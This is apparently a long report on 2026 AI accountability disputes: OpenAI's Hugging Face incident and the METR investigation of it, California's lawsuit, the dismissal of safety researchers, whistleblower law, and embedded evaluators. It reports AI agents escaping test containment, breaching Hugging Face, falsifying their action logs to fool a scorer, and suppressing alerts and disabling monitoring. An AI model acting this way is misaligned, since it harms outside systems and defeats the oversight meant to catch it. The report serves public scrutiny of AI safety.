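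A week later OpenAI added that the test environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access". This was accurate, but it covered only direct access. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the restriction was insufficient once agents could take over a shared service that had an Internet connection.

OpenAI's February statement that it monitored nearly all its internal use of Codex, its programming tool, had a similar gap. According to the August report, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on such coding work and not on research workloads like the ExploitGym tests. The February statement could therefore have been true while the riskiest runs went largely unmonitored. To find this gap, an outsider would have had to ask which uses the statement left out.

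The rule at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might not have closed this gap, because it applied only to large-scale internal use. OpenAI said that only a small number of its staff used the research model behind the attack, but the company also launched tens of thousands of agents, on several models, in the ExploitGym tests that began on July 8. The rule's wording is unclear about whether "large-scale" refers to the number of people or the number of agents.

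OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and testing, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI also says that in reviewing the incident it used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the system may still miss an unfamiliar kind. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

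### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI let outsiders examine the evidence. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who were joined by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in July and August. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

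OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier article, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. All seven concerned the models, their instructions and their conduct. The agreement ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its plans to prevent another, so the investigators had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's public assurances had been true.

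Within those limits they had remarkable access. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI said it had not redacted. They also found a good way to test whether OpenAI had given them enough. During the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 that concerned the attack. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the collection contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. When they repeated the test, they could trace 99 of 100 messages, so the true share of messages from missing agents is probably below 5%.

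OpenAI had announced that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. From the extra evidence, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had got the answers.

The investigators also found that the records were not fully reliable, because some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own action logs to try to fool the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear signs of this, though every example the investigators noticed was a small trial. They had to allow for these altered files, much as Beasley's committee had to work around the files Schön had deleted.

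OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, seems to contradict this. In it, OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. OpenAI may have meant different logs or different attempts. The investigators could not resolve the question because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreement.

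The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but said they might not have been able to tell.

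OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the arrangement and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an acknowledgement in the text, and they said it had not.

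Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way and gave them more data when they showed they needed it. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they write that they "stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

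Their candour is useful, but they still have a conflict of interest, like auditors who fear losing a client. Readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. Because of the redactions, readers also have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. But investigators who refused these terms would probably have seen no transcripts. The published report contains several findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the arrangement did not prevent serious criticism of the agents' behaviour. The narrow scope was a bigger weakness because it protected the company's own decisions from scrutiny.

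### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two areas of state law. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that OpenAI's assurances were fraudulent under this law, Bonta generally has to prove only that they were likely to deceive the public, which is easier than what investors must prove under Rule 10b-5.

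The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

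Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments strong enough to contain the models. He alleges that the company instead ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

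OpenAI's own timeline supports the allegation about missed signs. A team saw agents on the internet in late May, and responders let a test continue on June 27 after finding the message board. It is harder to judge whether the earlier assurances were misleading, because the complaint's introduction paraphrases them and the exact words will matter in court. If a model escapes, it could still be true that OpenAI tests models in isolated environments, but not that those environments could contain any model. The judge in the Cruise case similarly distinguished a loose description from a claim with a definite meaning. OpenAI could also point to weaknesses it had admitted, such as when it said in the February system card that its monitoring was not good enough to prevent harm.

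The complaint's title page does not list SB 53 among the laws it invokes. Attorney General Bonta could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies also resembles a claim under SB 53. But under the older laws, Bonta does not have to argue over which OpenAI document counted as the framework SB 53 requires, and a judge can order changes as well as impose penalties.

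Bonta also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 other times during testing. The introduction does not define losing control, so it is unclear how alarming this is. In late July, OpenAI had told the public that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's exposed passwords or keys, and nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The two accounts could both be accurate if most of the incidents were minor or if OpenAI discovered them later, but the public cannot tell without a list of them.

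Bonta says he could not get such a list either. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the investigators OpenAI invited saw far more raw evidence than a state prosecutor with legal power to demand it. The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to ask a judge for the records.

OpenAI rejects the accusation of secrecy. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident, had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. His first point is partly right, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real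 systems during tests, but a problem shared by other companies would not make OpenAI's assurances accurate.

Four nonprofit groups had filed a broader suit under the same Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to Bonta's. The groups quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe, including one from Anthropic's share-offering documents, and accept them as true. They argue that the companies are building the technology anyway, with no realistic plan to control it. A company that openly describes a danger is less likely to mislead anyone about it, but the description can also help plaintiffs prove that the company knew of the danger.

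### What accidents reveal

Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested its containment before July, because a test required the research model, with its safeguards off, and the environment meant to contain it. Comparing published documents would not have helped much, because none mentioned the events of May and June.

Hugging Face exposed the failure because it had good logs, staff who could interpret them and a willingness to disclose the break-in publicly. Many victims lack at least one of these. On May 26, seven weeks before the disclosure, OpenAI's agents had used other people's access keys to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack. Outsiders apparently did not learn whose agents were responsible until OpenAI described the episode in August.

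Accidents are therefore an unreliable check on any single claim, though they become more reliable as they accumulate. Suppose a company has 80 incidents, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public through a victim. The chance that all 80 stay hidden is about 0.02%. If each incident has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming public, that figure rises to about 45%. Small incidents that do no visible damage are probably closer to the second case, so a company could have many warnings before the public hears of one.

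A victim can also expose a problem only after being harmed. By July 6, OpenAI's records already showed the message board and the takeover of the software service. Anyone with the authority to read them and halt the tests could have acted that day, two days before the agents got back onto the internet and five days before they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

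## The OpenAI dismissals, 2026: what insiders and reporters can reveal

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, soon publicly identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs. The public evidence does not show who is right.

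In their joint letter, the three do not accuse OpenAI of publishing a false safety claim. But employees are often the only people who could expose one, and the dispute shows how risky it can be for them to talk to outsiders. California law protects some AI employees who take a concern to the government or a manager, but not if they take it to a reporter or an outside evaluator.

### What OpenAI says

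The Journal alleged that the three had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Riley's *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals" for breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It said an internal investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. At that stage it did not name the researchers or the organisation, or indicate what kind of information was involved.

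OpenAI issued a longer statement on October 9, the day after the researchers published their letter, saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the investigation also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI denied firing the researchers, or anyone else, for raising concerns. It praised their work and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

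The company has not described the breach. It told Fortune that the three had committed a number of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

### What the researchers say

Korbak, Wang and Balesni address their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They give separate explanations because each of them seems to have faced a different accusation.

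Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

Balesni's contacts with outsiders concerned a different project. He was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable, mainly by ensuring that people can read a model's written reasoning and spot misbehaviour in it. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

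Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says the company told her she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

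All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site that published an article on September 1 about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their work. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised it with them. Balesni went further than the letter, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

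### What is undisputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers, that it had itself brought METR in, or that Korbak's job involved dealing with METR. The three also acknowledge that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. The disagreement is over whether any of this broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

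Dated copies of OpenAI's policies and the messages in question might settle whether the researchers broke the rules. OpenAI has published neither. It calls the policies clear, while the letter describes them as still developing. Both sides have chosen their words carefully. The researchers write that they do not "believe" they went outside their mandates, which could be true even if they did so unknowingly. OpenAI's "pattern of misconduct" could mean anything from a serious leak to several careless emails.

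The company's motive is harder to establish, because an employer can enforce a genuine rule selectively. OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the company had let him go after he shared a safety document with outside researchers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

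Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. That is true, but the difficulty of proving it is also a reason not to assume it. Safety staff handle sensitive material and are expected to raise objections, so some of those who break a rule will have recently complained. Outsiders who know only the order of events can't tell whether someone was dismissed for the complaint or for breaking the rule.

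### Whom California protects

SB 53, the California law at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, also has rules for whistleblowers. An employee has to meet three conditions.

The first concerns the person's job. The law protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a model that its developer can no longer control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but a salesperson or an engineer who builds data centres probably doesn't.

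The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

Finally, the employee must tell someone the law lists: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

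An employer may not punish an employee for a disclosure that meets these conditions, or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule suits cases with mixed motives because the employee does not have to prove that the company's stated reason was invented. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

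In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments to the bill that narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. An earlier version also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Excluding contractors matters because developers hire them for some of their most revealing tests, such as the search for jailbreaks in Fable 5.1.

An older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, narrows the gap. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. An employee outside the safety teams can therefore report a suspected violation of SB 53 and be protected by the older law. The narrow definition in SB 53 is most harmful when an employee outside those teams sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

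Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably all met the first condition. But their letter does not describe a report of illegal conduct or of a specific catastrophic danger, and METR is not on the list of protected recipients. If they raised such a danger with their managers, those conversations might have been protected, and a court could ask whether the conversations contributed to the dismissals. Nothing either side has published shows that they did raise one. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in late October to protect the company's whistleblowers. Their request does not settle whether the three are legally whistleblowers.

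### An engineer who knows of a missing result

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. In one test, the new model outperforms most specialists. The developer leaves that test out of the system card and reports that the model is well below the company's threshold. The engineer thinks the omission is deliberate.

She is probably a covered employee, because her job is to assess a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether she has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken SB 53. The law requires only a summary of the company's risk assessments, so an omission is not automatically illegal. But if the missing result would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the verdict, she has a good argument that the card breaks the law's ban on misleading statements. The company might answer that experts had found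 the test flawed and that its statement was honest and reasonable. That could be a complete defence, but she would still be protected if she had reasonable cause for her belief.

SB 53 would not help her if the missing result showed that the model was bad at arithmetic, because that would have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If she worked on the company's billing software and a friend told her about the biology test, she would not be a covered employee. She could still try to rely on the Labor Code, but second-hand knowledge would make it harder to show that her belief was reasonable.

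The recipient matters just as much. She would have a strong claim to protection if she wrote to the attorney general or told her manager. If she sent the same document to METR or The Wall Street Journal, neither California law would clearly protect her, even if all her claims were correct. She could go to the attorney general first, but he might take months to act and might not say whether he is investigating.

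### Federal and European rules

The United States has no whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The second protection would help people report dangers that are not illegal. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the proposals before it.

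Securities law fills part of the gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects in a case with more than $1 million in penalties, even if the company is private. Such rewards seem to work in American health care, where employees expose an unusually large share of frauds. But the engineer would have to show that the missing result mattered to investors, and she would be paid only if the case succeeded.

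The European Union protects more people and, in some circumstances, lets them go to the press. Its Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. Since August 2026, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. People may report internally or go straight to the authorities. They may also go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if the authorities do not respond appropriately, usually within three months.

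An engineer in Dublin would therefore have a legal route to a newspaper that her colleague in San Francisco lacks. The colleague could still send information anonymously to the EU's AI Office, but European law would probably not help her if her American employer fired her.

### Equity, confidentiality and small teams

An employee can have good legal protection and still stay silent. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, and in 2024 OpenAI used that equity to discourage criticism. Departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned.

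Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put his equity at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's resignations, put it at 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after Vox reported on the terms in May and published some of the paperwork. The law had offered Kokotajlo little help, so publicity probably did more for him than the courts would have.

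Kokotajlo was still bound by a confidentiality agreement, which stops former staff from revealing private information. A non-disparagement agreement, by contrast, can stop them from criticising a company even when they use only public information. Most companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality agreements, but these agreements can also hide evidence that a safety claim is false.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the letter offered few details. This is a fair criticism, but readers could not tell whether the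 signatories were vague because strict agreements bound them or because they had nothing specific to reveal.

SB 53 now prevents a company from using such an agreement to block a protected report to the attorney general, but it does not free the employee to give the same facts to a reporter.

A company can also often work out who talked when the team is small. Suppose 60 people know about a bad test result, and an article contains three details, each known to only a third of them. If knowledge of each detail is spread independently, about two people know all three (60 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 2.2). The number would usually be higher because the same people tend to attend the same meetings, but the company may also have a log of who opened the document, which could narrow the list.

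Suspicion can fall on innocent people in the same way. Korbak had been investigating why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, which was also the subject of The Information's article. He would have been an obvious suspect whether or not he had anything to do with the leak. Reporters can protect a source by leaving out identifying details, but the story is often less convincing without them.

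Speaking out is safer in a large group. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on the pace of AI development. Hundreds of people can share an opinion about the industry, but only a few are likely to know that a particular result is missing from a system card.

### What reporters could establish about safety testing

Before the GPT-6 models, the most detailed reports about OpenAI's safety tests were about how little time they took. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Its sources were three people who withheld their names for fear of retaliation. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took only a week and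 that the schedule had been squeezed, but said a week was enough. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Both sides therefore agreed on how long the tests took but disagreed about whether that was long enough. Five senators wrote to Altman with questions later that month, and OpenAI published the model's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. None of this showed whether longer tests would have found a danger.

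The Financial Times had more sources for a similar story in April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told it that staff and outside groups now had days to assess new models, instead of the months they once had. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied on the record that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company said automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible, and the number of days alone is a poor measure of the quality of testing.

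OpenAI released o3 five days after the article. METR then wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time". A named organisation had now confirmed part of what the newspaper's unnamed sources described, although METR could speak only for its own work. OpenAI faced no penalty because no law set a minimum testing time, and SB 53 does not set one either.

The Information's article about Astra seems to have drawn more attention to a technical question that outsiders could not have investigated. Eight days after it appeared, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. These terms describe ways for a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot easily read. The office also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood Research any information they requested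 about the Hugging Face attack. The letter's footnotes cite a public post by Korbak, who was still at the company, so employees' knowledge reached Congress through a public statement as well as an anonymous leak. The letter did not oblige OpenAI to answer.

Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Here the central fact came from a named source, OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain, who said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' account of the story on September 28. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

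OpenAI had less reason to deny this story than the earlier ones. A cancelled release is embarrassing, but it also suggests that the company's safety tests can stop a product. OpenAI's confirmation therefore may not mean that it would be equally frank about a bad result on a model it wanted to sell.

The report established that OpenAI had made a decision and gave the company's reason for it. Outsiders had no access to the model, so they could not measure the deception themselves. They also could not see how close the model had come to passing. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but testing it would not show what had been wrong with GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both.

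## Evaluators inside the companies: what they may see and publish

Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. OpenAI and Anthropic had long invited a few organisations to do this, and in the autumn of 2026 both agreed to let some of them work inside the company. At least one public disagreement has followed, in November, when METR questioned Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. But the companies still choose the evaluators, decide how much they see, and can remove evidence from their reports.

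### Testing by invitation

METR and Apollo Research are two of the main private evaluators. Apollo specialises in models that covertly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies, but they too depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

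A company can withdraw its consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that neither company would give AISI its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the refusal did not last.

The access evaluators get depends on what they are assessing. To measure hacking ability, AISI has tested OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off, and OpenAI has disclosed that models reached the public internet in tests by AISI and by the security company Irregular. To judge a company's reasoning, an evaluator needs to read documents and talk to employees. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The following March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version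 of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work and assessed whether the cuts in the public version were justified, which gave readers an outside opinion on cuts they could not check themselves.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no money from the leading AI companies. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. In September, Faculty became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company with access to non-public material. The Next Web reported that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that evaluation should not work this way. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to urgently find other ways to pay evaluators. Financial auditors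 have lost clients after exposing fraud, which supports this view.

Evaluators who refuse AI companies' money can still have other ties to them. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading company are well suited to judge its models.

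Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access.

### A disagreement about a doubling

METR's most important disagreement with Anthropic is about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

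METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

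In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

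METR's suggestion is right, because nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard error of 0.2 (about 10%), there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but it was a mild overclaim because it was firmer than the company's private analysis. A reader of the public report could not have known this.

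METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

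Even so, the public is better off than it was in August, when it had only Anthropic's word. METR's disagreement is more informative than its agreement, because an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic changed its public position at about the same time. In the first week of November, the company said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's work may have prompted the change, but securities law may have too, because it gives a company selling shares a strong reason to disclose bad news.

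### The dispute over publication

Evaluators have asked to work inside the companies because tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

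In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. Both also promised freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

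On September 18 more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depended on their findings. They asked each company to admit several organisations and let them reveal where they disagreed. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, direct contact with the board, and protection from lawsuits or loss of funding after an unwelcome finding. They accepted redactions only for specific reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process. Without a deadline, a company could delay an unwelcome report by continuing to argue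 about what to remove.

Four days later OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give the company time to fix a problem before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing a weakness immediately would help attackers. But a delay also lets a company announce the problem and the fix together, which makes the problem look smaller.

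Reuters reported on October 13, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies had wanted strict control until at least October 5, and by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

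Neither company accepted this account in full. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports from new firms, it said, while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

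The companies do have secrets to protect. An evaluator could take knowledge of how one company trains its models to a rival, so the negotiators discussed having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two companies at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious people. But the secrets often overlap with the evidence about risk. For example, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is both a commercial advantage and the quantity used in its safety threshold.

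Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to remove a particular figure or technique from a report, but not to let a company approve the whole report, because a verdict such as "we think the threshold may have been crossed" gives competitors almost nothing they can use. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with financial auditors and with security testers hired to break into their systems.

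### The terms in November

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace but can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

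A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's terms, as do statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research group Transluce, describes Transluce's terms.

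| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests |
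| Publication | Its risk assessments, after any redactions | Two reports, after any redactions | One report, on released models only, after any redactions |

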